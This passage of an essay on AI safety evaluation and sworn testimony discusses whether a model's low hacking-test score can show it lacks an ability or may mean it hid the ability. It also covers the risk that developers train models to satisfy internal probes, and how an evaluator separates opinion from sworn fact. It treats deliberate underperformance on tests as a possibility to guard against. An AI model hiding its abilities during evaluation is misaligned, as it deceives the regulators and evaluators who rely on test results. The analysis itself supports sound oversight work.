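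The best reply is that regulators in other fields don't demand proof of safety either. They allow aircraft and medical devices into use based on tests, estimated failure rates and a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Many AI laws similarly require companies to show how they manage risk, but not to prove that a model is harmless. By that standard, behavioural tests only have to provide evidence that a model is less likely to be dangerous.

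Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what can go wrong. AI has no comparable limits. They also think the paperwork some laws require cannot deliver the level of safety claimed in those laws.

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that it is hiding it, but the reply is right that these explanations need not be equally likely. If models rarely hide their abilities, a low score is still useful evidence. To judge how useful, a regulator needs to estimate how often models hide them, and behavioural tests alone are a poor way to do that. The argument that a low score fits both explanations is therefore stronger against treating the score as proof than against treating it as one reason among several.

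Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their remedy also carries two risks. A developer could train a model to satisfy a probe without making it safer, and people might trust the result too much because it looks more scientific. Seth and Sankarapu propose testing the remedy in a voluntary pilot, with several kinds of internal evidence, before any law requires it.

Their criticism largely doesn't apply to Kerr's statement, because she doesn't claim that Heron-3 lacks any capability. It would apply if her employer quoted the statement as proof that the model can't hack.

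### What a supervisor may add as opinion

Unlike a breath-test supervisor in Texas, Kerr can't rely on a legislature having accepted the science behind her test. She may still have useful views on its validity, but she has to give her reasons and label them as opinion:

| Must not appear as sworn fact | Opinion Kerr could give | Reasons she should attach |
|---|---|---|
| "The tasks measure hacking ability." | "The tasks cover attacks on web servers well, but not attacks that rely on tricking employees." | A list of the methods covered; results from people who solved the tasks without the answers |
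| "19% is the most Heron-3 can score." | "A larger budget would probably raise the score." | Scores at half a million, 1 million and 2 million tokens |
| "Heron-3 did not hide its abilities." | "I saw no sign that it underperformed on purpose." | How many transcripts she read; how often the model mentioned a test; what this check would miss |
| "The result applies to later versions." | "Better tools could take this model past the threshold." | The one-point margin; results with other tools |

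The sentences in the first column may be true, but Kerr can't know that from the records. In the second column, she claims only that she is giving her honest judgement, and she gives reasons that another expert can use to disagree with her.

Kerr should not give an opinion on whether Heron-3 would help a real attacker unless she has the expertise. Running a test well doesn't qualify someone to predict how criminals would use the model. An experienced security researcher could give that opinion, and for a biological test it should come from someone who knows the laboratory work. Either expert would need evidence beyond the score, such as trials with people.

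The opinions should go in a separate signed document, so that nobody can quote them as if they were part of the sworn record. The developer should not be able to edit them. If Kerr thinks Heron-3 would pass the threshold with 4 million tokens, she should be free to say so there, even though the score she swore to is below the threshold.
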